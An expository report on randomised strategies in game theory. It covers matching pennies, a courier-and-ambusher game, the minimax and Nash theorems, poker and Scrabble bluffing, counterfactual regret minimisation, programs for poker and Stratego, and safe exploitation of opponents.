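# Randomised strategies in game theory and behavioural measures of coherence

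## Games, strategies and what it means to randomise

Matching pennies is one of the simplest games in game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with decisions whose outcome also depends on what other people decide. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal it at the same moment. If the coins match, one player (the matcher) wins a dollar from the other (the mismatcher). If they differ, the mismatcher wins a dollar from the matcher. Neither player can do well by always choosing the same side. To keep any opponent from taking advantage, a player must pick heads or tails at random with equal chances. A player who understands the game perfectly may therefore show heads on one occasion and tails on the next, although nothing about the situation has changed.

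| | Mismatcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Matcher shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In each cell the first number is the matcher's gain in dollars and the second is the mismatcher's.

### Why a predictable player loses

If the mismatcher always shows heads, a matcher who notices will show heads too and win every round. If the mismatcher shows heads 60 per cent of the time, a matcher who always shows heads wins 60 per cent of the rounds, an average gain of 20 cents a round. A mismatcher who shows each side equally often, but switches sides from one round to the next 60 per cent of the time, loses the same 20 cents to a matcher who expects a switch every time. These losses depend on the opponent spotting the habit. Against someone who tosses a fair coin, all of these mismatchers break even on average.

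Edgar Allan Poe described such an opponent in his story "The Purloined Letter", the starting point for an experiment in *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle* (Eliaz and Rubinstein, 2011). A schoolboy in the story plays "even and odd", in which one child hides some marbles in his hand and the other guesses whether the number is even or odd. The schoolboy wins all the marbles in the school by judging how far ahead each opponent thinks. A simpleton who held an even number in the first round will switch to odd in the second. A slightly cleverer child will think of that switch, reject it as too obvious, and stay with even.

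People have since built machines that, like the schoolboy, try to predict an opponent's choices. In 1953 the information theorist Claude Shannon described one that tries to predict whether a person will push a lever left or right, and scores a point whenever it succeeds. It "looks for certain types of patterns in the behavior of its human opponent", he wrote in a memo quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023). *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) describes a more recent program, which updates its model of the opponent during play. It relies on a theory close to the schoolboy's, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Against a fair coin, both machines and the schoolboy would guess correctly only half the time on average.

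Ordinary players do not randomise perfectly, though this is easy to miss from their win rates. Eliaz and Rubinstein paired students at New York University for 24 rounds of matching pennies, in which the "guesser" won by matching the other player, the "misleader". In theory, each should win half the rounds. Across 55 pairs the guessers won 52.6 per cent, and if they had no real advantage, an average that high would occur only about 3 per cent of the time. Eliaz and Rubinstein point out that even if both players independently showed the same side 60 per cent of the time, the guesser would win only 52 per cent of the rounds. A win rate close to a half is therefore compatible with play that a better opponent could exploit quite heavily.

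### The basic terms

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game by its players (whoever makes the choices), the pure strategies open to each of them, and their payoffs. A *payoff* is a number for how much a player values an outcome. In matching pennies it can be the dollars won or lost, but in general payoffs must also capture attitudes to risk. For example, a cautious player might assign 10 to the best of three outcomes, 9 to the middle one and 0 to the worst. That player would prefer the middle outcome to any gamble between the other two that gave less than a 90% chance of the best. This example comes from Osborne's (2004) textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, which also supplies the algebra below.

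An *expected payoff* is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Let q be the probability that the mismatcher shows heads. The matcher's expected payoffs are then:

- from heads: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1
- from tails: q × (−1) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − 2q

When q is 0.6, heads is worth 0.2 and tails is worth −0.2, which is the 20 cents a round of the earlier example.

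A *pure strategy* is a complete plan that names one definite action for every situation a player may face. In a single round of matching pennies, the plan could simply be "show heads". A plan for two rounds must give a first move, then a second move for each of the four possible outcomes of the first round. That makes five instructions with two options each, or 32 possible plans. Some of the instructions cover situations that the plan itself rules out, such as what to do after opening with tails when the plan is to open with heads. This is one reason to use the word "strategy" carefully. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that the conventional interpretation of the word does not match how game theorists use it, and that this often leads to confusion.

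A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and the player draws one strategy from it to play. Tossing a fair coin and showing whatever comes up is a mixed strategy, and so is showing heads with probability 0.6. A pure strategy is the extreme case in which one plan has probability 1.

A *best response* is a strategy that gives the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the others. If q is above one half, the matcher's only best response is heads, and if q is below one half it is tails. To see what happens at exactly one half, let p be the probability that the matcher shows heads. The matcher's expected payoff is

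p(2q − 1) + (1 − p)(1 − 2q) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

When q is one half, the second factor is zero and p makes no difference. Heads, tails and every mixture of the two earn zero on average. Game theorists say a player is *indifferent* between actions that have the same expected payoff. Osborne shows that in any game with two players and two actions each, a strategy that mixes the two actions is never the only best response. So when the opponent tosses a fair coin, the matcher gains nothing by tossing one too.

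A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because in every cell one player loses a dollar and would have won a dollar by showing the other side. If the players can mix, the only equilibrium is for both to show heads with probability one half. Suppose the mismatcher shows heads more than half the time. The matcher's best response is then to show heads every time, but the mismatcher's best response to that is to show tails every time, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out the mismatcher favouring tails, and the matcher favouring either side.

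Matching pennies is also a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. By the minimax theorem, every finite two-player zero-sum game has a *value*, which *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines as the amount that one player can guarantee to receive at least and the other can guarantee to pay at most. The value of matching pennies is zero, so the 20 cents per round that a 60/40 player can lose measures how exploitable that player is.

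### Action, strategy and record

Somebody's "play" can mean three things. An action is a single showing of the coin. The strategy is the plan or set of probabilities that produced the action. The record is the list of actions over many rounds, and it is normally all an observer has.

Only a strategy can be mixed. A single play of heads is neither random nor patterned, and can be judged only by whether it was a best response to what the opponent was doing. Against a fair coin, heads and tails are both best responses. People readily credit records of play with properties that belong to strategies. Twenty-four heads in a row look like the work of a player who always shows heads, yet a fair coin will produce that record about once in 16.8 million attempts, as often as any other particular sequence of 24. A perfectly alternating record of the same length looks balanced because it contains twelve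 heads and twelve tails, but it may come from a rule that an opponent could easily beat.

Osborne describes two arrangements that produce the same frequencies in a large population of people who play the matcher. In the first, everybody tosses a fair coin each time. In the second, nobody randomises; half of them always show heads, the other half always show tails, and the players for each game are drawn at random. Either way, an opponent faces heads with probability one half in every game, so Osborne treats the two as equivalent for finding the equilibrium. The difference matters to someone who wants to judge an individual. Over ten games, a fixed player will always show the same side, while a coin tosser will do so only about once in 512 tries.

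Following individuals helps, but it does not settle every case. A player could toss a coin 24 times at home, write down the results, and then read the moves off the list. By the definition above this is a mixed strategy, since the player has drawn one plan at random from a set of plans. But once the list is finished, the player is also carrying out a pure strategy. An opponent who has seen the list wins every round, although the moves are as unpredictable as fair coin tosses to an opponent who has not.

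Short records are also noisy. If both players randomise evenly, the guesser will win between 10 and 14 rounds of a 24-round match about 70 per cent of the time, so a score of 15 to 9 is very weak evidence of how either player chose. Eliaz and Rubinstein needed 1,320 rounds to detect the guessers' advantage, and even then the evidence was fairly modest.

### Chosen randomness and error

A player who tosses a coin and shows the result has chosen to randomise, and means to show whichever side comes up. A player who decides on heads but fumbles the coin and shows tails has made an error, and would take the move back if the rules allowed it. The same is true of a player who miscalculates and picks an action that a correct calculation would have ruled out.

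The distinction concerns how an action came about, which the results may not reveal. Suppose a mismatcher intends to show heads in every round but is so clumsy that the coin lands tails half the time, independently of earlier rounds. This player matches the equilibrium probabilities exactly, so no opponent can exploit the player's choices. The incompetence shows only when something changes. If the player's hands became steady, for example, a matcher who noticed the pattern would win every round.

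In real play, deliberate randomness and error probably occur together. Eliaz and Rubinstein propose a model in which a player sometimes tosses a biased coin to decide whether to repeat the previous action, and at other times predicts the opponent's next move from their last one and tries to give the best reply, but may make a mistake. They assume that misleaders make more mistakes than guessers, because doing the opposite of an expected move is more complicated than copying it, and that guessers think strategically more often. For a reasonable range of parameter values, guessers in the model win about 52 per cent of rounds, which is close to the students' result. However, a model with several adjustable parameters can match one win rate without correctly explaining it.

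Evidence can count against the claim that a choice was an error. In an example from Osborne that involves no opponent, people first choose between $2 million for certain and a gamble that gives a 10 per cent chance of $10 million, an 89 per cent chance of $2 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $2 million and a 10 per cent chance of $10 million. Many say they would take the certain $2 million in the first case and the chance of $10 million in the second, but no assignment of payoffs makes both choices strictly better than the alternatives. If these people were almost indifferent each time and slipped once, and slips were equally likely in either direction, the opposite inconsistent pair of answers should be about as common. Osborne reports that experiments by Conlisk in 1989 found a marked asymmetry. The choices were hypothetical, so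 this evidence is only suggestive, but it counts against the idea that the inconsistency was merely symmetrical noise.

The rest of this report concerns what an observer can conclude when a player acts differently in identical situations. The player may be skilled, mixing moves in the right proportions so that nobody can predict the next one. The player may be indifferent because the options are equally good. Or the behaviour may be disordered, with no stable aim or no ability to carry one out. All three can produce much the same record, yet researchers use such records to measure *coherence*, meaning that behaviour fits together as the pursuit of stable aims. Some measures test for consistent preferences and others for low variance across repeated attempts, and a player who mixes well could score badly on either.

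## Why the best play in some games is random

In matching pennies the right odds are easy to guess because the two sides of the coin are interchangeable. Most games lack this symmetry, so the players have to calculate the odds. Suppose a courier must take one of two roads, A or B, and an ambusher can watch only one of them. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. Road A is perfectly safe if unwatched and dangerous if watched, while road B is moderately risky either way. The table gives the courier's chance of getting through.

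| | Ambusher watches A | Ambusher watches B |
|---|---|---|
| Courier takes A | 50% | 100% |
| Courier takes B | 90% | 70% |

The courier wants this number to be high and the ambusher wants it to be low. The game is zero-sum because every percentage point one player gains is lost by the other.

### Finding the right odds

Once the ambusher catches on, a courier who always takes A will get through half the time, and one who always takes B will get through 70 per cent of the time. So 70 per cent is the most that a pure strategy can guarantee.

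Now let the courier take A with probability p. The chance of getting through is:

- if the ambusher watches A: 0.5p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.4p
- if the ambusher watches B: p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.3p

An ambusher who knows p will watch whichever road gives the lower result. As p rises, the first expression falls and the second rises, so the courier's worst case is best where they are equal. Setting 0.9 − 0.4p equal to 0.7 + 0.3p gives p = 2/7. Both expressions then equal 11/14, so the courier can count on a rate of 78.6 per cent whatever the ambusher does.

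The same method works for the ambusher. If the ambusher watches road A with probability q, a courier on road A gets through with probability 0.5q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.5q, and a courier on road B gets through with probability 0.9q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 + 0.2q. These are equal when q = 3/7, and both are then 11/14, as before. The courier can guarantee this probability, about 78.6 per cent, and the ambusher can prevent anything higher, so it is the value of the game.

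At the best odds, the courier takes A on fewer than a third of trips, even though it is the only road that can ever be completely safe. Mixing improves on the best pure strategy only if p is more than zero and less than one half, and the improvement is greatest at p = 2/7. A courier who tosses a fair coin gets through 70 per cent of the time if the ambusher always watches A, which is no better than taking B every day.

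### The minimax theorem

Von Neumann (1928) first proved the minimax theorem in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"). *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains the theorem by asking whether it is better to choose first or second when the other player can see the first choice. In a zero-sum game, going first can hurt a player but never help.

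Having to name a road first puts either player at a large disadvantage. If the courier goes first, he can do no better than choose B and get through 70 per cent of the time. If the ambusher goes first, his best choice is to watch A, and the courier then takes B and gets through 90 per cent of the time. But if whoever goes first announces only probabilities, and then draws the road in private, the courier gets through 78.6 per cent of the time in either order. The minimax theorem shows that the order stops mattering in this way in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Each side has a strategy, possibly mixed, that it could announce in advance without doing any worse.

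Von Neumann and his co-author Oskar Morgenstern later realised that the theorem also follows from a central result about linear programming, the mathematics of maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. A computer can therefore calculate the optimal probabilities for any game small enough to write out as a table.

The guarantee is a strong one. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, points out that somebody who plays optimally and gets to play both sides equally often (White and Black in chess, for example) cannot lose on average against any opponent. But the theorem has limits:

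- It does not make every game winnable. The ambusher can play perfectly and still see 78.6 per cent of the deliveries go past.
- It concerns averages. Any single courier either arrives or does not.
- It does not promise the largest possible gain against a weak opponent, which may require a departure from the equilibrium odds.
- It covers only two players with directly opposed interests.

### Exploitability

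The *exploitability* of a strategy in a zero-sum game measures how far it falls short of optimal. It is the amount by which the strategy's expected payoff falls below the value when the opponent knows the strategy and plays the best response to it. For the courier, always taking A has an exploitability of 28.6 percentage points. Always taking B has an exploitability of 8.6 points, as does choosing by a fair coin toss, and the 2/7 mixture has an exploitability of zero.

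The opponent in this definition knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. In a guest lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the former poker professional Matt Hawrilenko quoted his friend Jerrod Ankenman, who said that if he played optimally, he could write down what he would do in every situation and hand over the paper, "and you couldn't beat me". The paper would have to contain instructions such as "call half the time", not the results of the coin tosses.

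Like mixing, exploitability is a property of the strategy, so a courier ambushed on road A may still have been playing optimally.

### Nash's theorem

Many games are not zero-sum, or have more than two players. Nash proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) that these games still have an equilibrium if there are finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies. He gave a more elementary proof in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951).

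The later proof starts from any set of mixed strategies, one per player, and adjusts the probabilities. If a player would have done better by using a pure strategy instead of the current mixture, the proof raises that strategy's probability according to the gain, then rescales the player's probabilities so that they add up to one. This adjustment is continuous, so small changes in the starting point make only small changes in the result. A theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer implies that any such adjustment must leave at least one starting point unchanged. Nash showed that at such a point no player can do better by switching strategies, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

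The theorem would be false if it allowed only pure strategies, because matching pennies and the courier game have no pure-strategy equilibrium.

Nash's theorem covers far more games than von Neumann's but delivers much less in each. In a two-player zero-sum game all equilibria give the same payoffs, and a player can take a strategy from any one of them without asking which the opponent has in mind. Neither is true in general. In one of Nash's examples, two players each choose between two options. They get 1 each if their choices match and lose 10 each if they do not. Matching on either option is an equilibrium. But if one player aims for the first equilibrium and the other for the second, each is following an equilibrium strategy and both lose 10. (Tossing fair coins is an equilibrium too, and costs each of them 4.5 on average.)

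Another of his examples has two pure equilibria, in which the players score 1 and 2 points or 2 and 1. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both lose a quarter of a point on average. A mixed equilibrium can therefore be bad for everyone. Outside two-player zero-sum games, mixing at equilibrium odds is not by itself evidence of good play.

With three or more players, the guarantee no longer holds, even when the game is zero-sum. Nash solved a small three-player poker game in which each player holds one card, high or low. In its only equilibrium, the first player opens the betting with a high card 31 per cent of the time, and the third player, if nobody has bet yet, bluffs with a low card 64 per cent of the time. Each player's strategy is a best response to the other two, but if two players change theirs, the third may get less than the equilibrium payoff. Schmid cites the loss of this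 guarantee as a reason to concentrate on two-player games.

### Why a poker player should bluff

Poker shows why a player with hidden information has to be unpredictable. In a simple version with a single bet, the pot starts at 1. The bettor is equally likely to hold a certain winner or a certain loser, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can check or bet 1. After a check, both players show their hands and the better hand takes the pot. After a bet, the caller can fold, giving up the pot, or put in 1 to see the hands.

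With a winner, the bettor should always bet, since the bettor loses nothing if the caller folds and wins an extra 1 if the caller calls. The harder decision is whether to bluff with a loser. If the bettor never bluffs, the caller will learn to fold to every bet, and the bettor will win 1 with winners and nothing with losers, an average of 0.5. If the bettor bluffs with every loser, the caller will learn to call every time, and the bettor will win 2 with winners and lose 1 with losers, which also averages 0.5.

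To find the best mixture, start with the caller, who calls with probability c. A bluff wins the pot when the caller folds and loses the bet when the caller calls, so it earns (1 − c) × 1 − c × 1 = 1 − 2c on average. Giving up earns zero. If c is below one half, the bettor profits by bluffing every time. If c is above one half, the bettor does best by never bluffing and profiting from the extra calls when holding a winning hand. The caller avoids both by calling exactly half the time.

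Now let b be the fraction of losing hands with which the bettor bluffs. For each winning hand the bettor bets, there are b bluffs. A call gains 2 against a bluff (the pot and the bet) and loses 1 against a winning hand, so calling is worth the same as folding when 2b = 1. The bettor should therefore bluff with half the losing hands, which makes one bet in three a bluff.

At these odds the bettor averages 0.75, which is 50% more than either an honest player or a constant bluffer could guarantee. The extra money comes from the winning bets, since the bluffs only break even. Because the caller has to guard against bluffs, half of the winning bets get called, and a winning bet earns 1.5 on average instead of 1.

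Hawrilenko derived formulas for a pot of size p and a bet of 1. The caller should call p/(p + 1) of the time, and the bettor should make 1/(p + 1) bluffs for every bet with a winner. In his example the pot is 2, so the caller calls two thirds of the time and the bettor bluffs once for every three bets with a winner. The bettor should bluff less when the pot is bigger, because the caller has more reason to call. Hawrilenko admitted he had found this counterintuitive, since a bigger pot also means more money to steal.

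### Games that need no mixing

Some simultaneous games do not require mixing. If only 65 per cent of deliveries on road A got through even when nobody was watching it, B would be better whichever road the ambusher watched. The courier should then take B every day, and the ambusher should watch B every day.

Mixing is never necessary in finite games of *perfect information*, such as chess or Go, where the players move in turn and can see everything that has happened. A player can in principle solve such a game backwards. The player first marks each position that is one move from the end with the result of the best move available, then goes back a move and chooses again using those marks, and continues to the starting position. Every position then has a move at least as good as any other, and always picking that move is an optimal pure strategy. Such a strategy therefore exists for chess, although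 nobody could carry out the whole calculation. A chess player can still vary openings to surprise an opponent or for fun, but even a perfect opponent could not exploit a player who always made the same optimal moves.

Random play can be best when information is hidden. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares that their own pieces occupy or could move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), which presents a superhuman program for the game, notes that if a player's pure strategy is known, the opponent is in effect playing ordinary chess, while that player still can't see the whole board. It gives an opening position where White can gain almost a pawn on average by usually developing a knight and occasionally bringing out the queen, because Black has no single reply that deals with both threats.

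Even in games with hidden information, players do not always need to randomise. In poker the deal is already random, so a bettor with many possible worthless hands could bluff with a fixed half of them, and the caller could not distinguish this from bluffing at random half the time. The Fog of War paper notes that some small poker endgames have deterministic strategies that are close to optimal. The need to randomise is greater in games like Fog of War chess, where chance gives the players no private information.

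### A bluff in Scrabble

Scrabble players hide their tiles, so in theory the game could call for mixed strategies. In *Bluffing in Scrabble*, Ballard and Chow (2025) constructed what they believe is the first published position where it does.

The player to move trails by 344 points to 476, with two tiles left in the bag. The player's only hope is to use all seven tiles on the following turn, which earns a 50-point bonus. The player prepares for this by playing DITZ in one of two places. The first place sets up MONKEYS, which the player might be able to make with the rack in the puzzle, and the player will win if the opponent fails to block it. The second seems to set up DONKEYS, which the player cannot make because the D is missing. If the opponent blocks DONKEYS, the player can play MONKEYS and tie. The opponent cannot see whether the player has the D or the M, and so must either block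 the bigger apparent threat or second-guess the player and block the other one.

| | Opponent blocks the apparent threat | Opponent second-guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Player bluffs | Tie (0) | Loss (−1) |
| Player sets up the real word | Loss (−1) | Win (+1) |

These results assume that the player draws the tile needed and that the right tile stays in the bag. If the player bluffs with probability b, the expected result is b − 1 against a block and 1 − 2b against a second guess. Both equal −1/3 when b = 2/3. By the same calculation, the opponent should block two thirds of the time. If the opponent knew that the player always bluffed, the opponent would second-guess every time and the player would never escape.

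The choice makes little practical difference, since the necessary tiles turn up only once in 72 times. Ballard and Chow say that they contrived the position carefully and that bluffs of this kind are probably wrong in most real games. They also could not fully verify the solution with the Scrabble programs they used because, as far as they know, no existing program can handle mixed strategies.

The player also has an equilibrium strategy that involves no coin, so the optimal strategy is not necessarily mixed, as they describe it, without some qualification. Twelve different racks could lead to the critical choice, six with the D and six with the M. The player can always bluff with four of the six M racks, always set up with the other two, and split the D racks the same way. Someone who could see the tiles would find this player perfectly consistent, while the opponent would face the same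 odds as before. The opponent, however, must randomise. Only one of her racks matters here, so she has nothing to base a rule on, and each of her pure strategies would let the player do better than −1/3.

### How a computer finds the odds

Real games are too big to solve by equating two expressions. Even the smallest version of poker that people commonly play for money, two-player limit Texas hold'em (in which the rules fix the size of each bet), has nearly 10¹⁸ states. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced what became the standard method, *counterfactual regret minimisation*, or CFR. A computer plays against itself and gradually shifts towards the actions it should have taken more often.

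The *regret* of a strategy is how much more the best fixed action would have earned over the same rounds. After each round, CFR updates a running total for every action by adding what that action would have earned minus what the current strategy earned. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive totals, each with probability proportional to its total. If no total is positive, it chooses among all actions with equal probability.

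The courier game is small enough to follow by hand. In round one both sides split evenly, and 77.5 per cent of deliveries get through. Always taking B would have raised this to 80 per cent and always taking A would have lowered it to 75. So B has a regret of +2.5 points and A has −2.5, and in round two the courier takes B every time. The ambusher would have done better by always watching A, and in round two does so. But with the courier on road B, watching B would have been 20 points better. That brings the ambusher's total for B to 12.5 points, against 7.5 for A, so in round three the ambusher watches A with probability 7.5/20, or 37.5 per cent. Carrying on in this way gives:

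| Round | Courier takes A | Ambusher watches A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 89% | 0% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% |
| 8 | 100% | 70% |

Each side keeps adjusting to the other, and in any round one of them may be playing a strategy that is very easy to exploit. But their average strategies over all rounds approach the equilibrium. After eight rounds the averages are 42 per cent for the courier and 32 per cent for the ambusher, still some way from the equilibrium values of 28.6 and 42.9 per cent, so a computer has to run many more rounds.

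In a game with several moves, CFR does this separately at each *information set*, which is a group of situations that the player cannot tell apart. In poker, for example, an information set contains every deal that is consistent with the player's own cards and the betting so far. One iteration goes as follows:

1. At each information set, calculate what each action would earn on average if both players otherwise kept to their current strategies, and subtract what the current mixture earns.
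2. Multiply the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead there, supposing that the player was trying to get there. This supposition is the "counterfactual" part, and it lets the program learn about situations that its current strategy avoids.
3. Add the result to the running total for that action, and set the probabilities for the next iteration from the totals.

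At the end, the program returns a weighted average of its strategies. At each information set, it gives more weight to the iterations in which the player was more likely to reach that set.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at each information set, so it is enough to reduce each of those independently. The bound on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations, so four times as many iterations halve it. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret is below a small number ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by departing from the average strategies.

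To make hold'em manageable, Zinkevich and colleagues first grouped similar card sequences, cutting the game to about 1.6 × 10¹² states. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the strategy's exploitability was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. The 2.2 figure applies only within the simplified game. An opponent who used distinctions that the grouping erased could have won more, and the researchers could not calculate how much.

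### From poker to Stratego

*SpinGPT* (2025), a paper on poker-playing language models, summarises the best-known successes of CFR. In 2015 a program called Cepheus computed a nearly perfect equilibrium strategy for two-player limit hold'em. In 2017 two programs beat professionals at the no-limit game, where players can bet any amount they have. DeepStack, which Schmid helped to build, combined CFR with neural networks that estimate the value of a position. Libratus beat champion players partly by making very large "overbets". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that these were not part of top-level human play at the time.

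Pluribus followed in 2019 and beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, although one of the top players finished roughly even. Its strategy had no equilibrium guarantee because the game had six players. Libratus and Pluribus computed their basic strategies with a version of CFR that samples parts of the game instead of all of it, according to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*.

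CFR is still in use. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) calls it the standard baseline for computing equilibria in two-player no-limit hold'em, and *GPU-CFR* (2026) claims an 80-fold speed-up on graphics processors. But the most striking recent results are in games with much more hidden information. A hold'em player can have only 1,326 starting hands. In Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, and the methods that worked for poker require too much computation.

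*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train and was the first program to beat the best human players at Stratego. It learns by playing against itself and making winning decisions more likely. Simple versions of this approach tend to cycle between strategies, much as the courier and ambusher do in the table above. Ataraxos dampens the cycles with a penalty that restrains the strategy, and shrinks both the penalty and the size of each adjustment as training goes on. During a game, it also guesses at the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out possible continuations, and adjusts its probabilities again before moving.

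*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) applies an even simpler form of self-play to Generals.io, an online strategy game in which much of the map is hidden. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

A program can beat champions and still be easy to exploit, and nobody can compute exact exploitability for a game the size of Stratego. The test of Ataraxos went some way towards measuring it. Sokota and colleagues paid Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, to play 20 games over three weeks. They told him that the program would not adapt to him, and they gave him time between games to look for weaknesses. These conditions would have made a predictable program easy to exploit. Niemeijer won one game, drew four and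 lost fifteen. Twenty games is a small number for finding a flaw, but the result suggests that any flaw was at least hard to find. The match had to be that long partly because "strong play in Stratego requires substantial randomization", which lets good players sometimes beat better ones.

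## Randomising to gain from an opponent

A player who keeps to the equilibrium odds in a two-player zero-sum game is safe, but may win very little from an opponent who plays badly. In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time, which breaks even on average against everybody. Suppose an opponent plays rock 40 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 per cent each. If a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the average payoffs against this opponent are:

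- rock: 0.3 − 0.3 = 0
- paper: 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1
- scissors: 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

Always playing paper therefore earns 0.1 a round. No mixture can beat that, because a mixture earns a weighted average of these three numbers, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, show that payoffs average in the same way in games with many moves, such as poker. So if the opponent's strategy is known and fixed, some pure strategy is always a best response, and randomising earns nothing extra. A player who varies anyway may be indifferent between several actions or may be making a mistake.

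The player may also doubt that the opponent is known and fixed. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in this game, because an opponent who switches to scissors wins every round. The player ends up behind if the opponent makes that switch in more than one round in eleven.

### Trading gain for safety

One compromise is to play paper in a third of the rounds and choose among rock, paper and scissors with equal probability in the rest. A better one is to play rock a third of the time and paper two thirds of the time, and never play scissors.

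| Strategy | Gain per round from the biased opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Even mixture | 0 | 0 |
| Paper in a third of rounds, otherwise even mixture | 0.033 | 0.333 |
| Rock one third, paper two thirds | 0.067 | 0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.1 | 1 |

The third strategy earns twice as much as the second for the same exposure. All of the gain comes from paper. Rock earns nothing from the biased opponent and is included only to protect against scissors, which would beat paper.

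Johanson and colleagues showed how to compute such compromises in much larger games. Their method starts with a model of how the opponent plays and a level of confidence in that model, say 90 per cent. It then sets up a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with 90 per cent probability and can otherwise play freely, without the player ever learning which is the case. The player's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a *restricted Nash response*. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it is the third row of the table for any confidence between about 83 and 95 per cent. Below that range it is the even mixture, and above it the strategy is to always choose paper.

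A restricted Nash response gains at least as much against the opponent model as any other strategy that is no more exploitable. Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit hold'em. They modelled seven poker programs, typically from five million recorded hands each, and computed an approximate best response and a restricted response to each. One program, A60, was a failed attempt at an interesting program and had very large weaknesses. The table gives results in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

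| Strategy | Against A60 | Worst result against the other programs | Average over all eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model of A60 | +2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | +582 | −45 | +78 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | +93 | 0 (against itself) | +56 |

The best response was very profitable against the opponent it was designed to beat, but lost to all the others. The restricted response made almost three quarters less profit, but it still won six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium strategy did, and it lost little against other opponents. The researchers had chosen the confidence level so that the restricted response's exploitability in a simplified version of poker was about 100.

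They also built adaptive players that switched between four counter-strategies based on results. The version that used restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium strategy against two programs that had not been used to build it, while the version that used best responses did badly against them. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) later adapted the approach to cases where the player has seen very little of the opponent, as is usual in a real match.

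### Guaranteeing the value while exploiting

A stricter aim is to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. Jeary and Turrini (2023) call this safe opponent exploitation in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. It is impossible in rock-paper-scissors, because the only strategy that guarantees the value is to play each move with equal probability, and that strategy breaks even on average against every opponent.

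Poker gives a player more room to exploit an opponent safely, because some mistakes cost the opponent money even against equilibrium play. The near-equilibrium program in the last table won 93 from A60 without trying to exploit it. Over a long match, a player could risk that surplus by targeting A60's weaknesses and still average at least the value of the game if the attempt failed. Winnings from lucky cards do not count towards the surplus, because a player who risked them would have nothing to offset the losses from unlucky cards. According to *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), Ganzfried and Sandholm studied such strategies in 2015, with an explicit safety allowance that depends on a model of the opponent and the match history.

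The 2026 paper's own method generates candidate counter-strategies from the frequencies of the opponent's actions so far, and calculates each one's exact worst case before using it. This works only in games small enough to solve. In no-limit hold'em, where players have only approximate equilibrium strategies, Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the player's own approximate strategy, which is a weaker guarantee but one the player can meet. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the restricted Nash response to games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum, by assuming that each opponent follows a model with some probability and otherwise responds optimally.

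### Committing to a mixture

Randomising can itself benefit a player when the opponent reacts to it. Suppose a leader can make a *commitment*, which means fixing a strategy, possibly a mixed one, that the follower observes before choosing their own. The follower sees the probabilities but not the result of the draw. In each cell below, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
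|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. If the two choose simultaneously, the follower can work this out and plays Left, so the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2.

Now suppose the leader commits to Up with probability u. The follower earns u from Left and 1 − u from Right, so Right is at least as good as Left when u is no more than one half. If the follower plays Right, the leader earns 3u + 2(1 − u) = 2 + u. At u = 1/2 the leader earns 2.5, provided the follower, who is now indifferent, breaks the tie in the leader's favour. A leader who would rather not depend on that can play Up 49 per cent of the time and earn 2.49.

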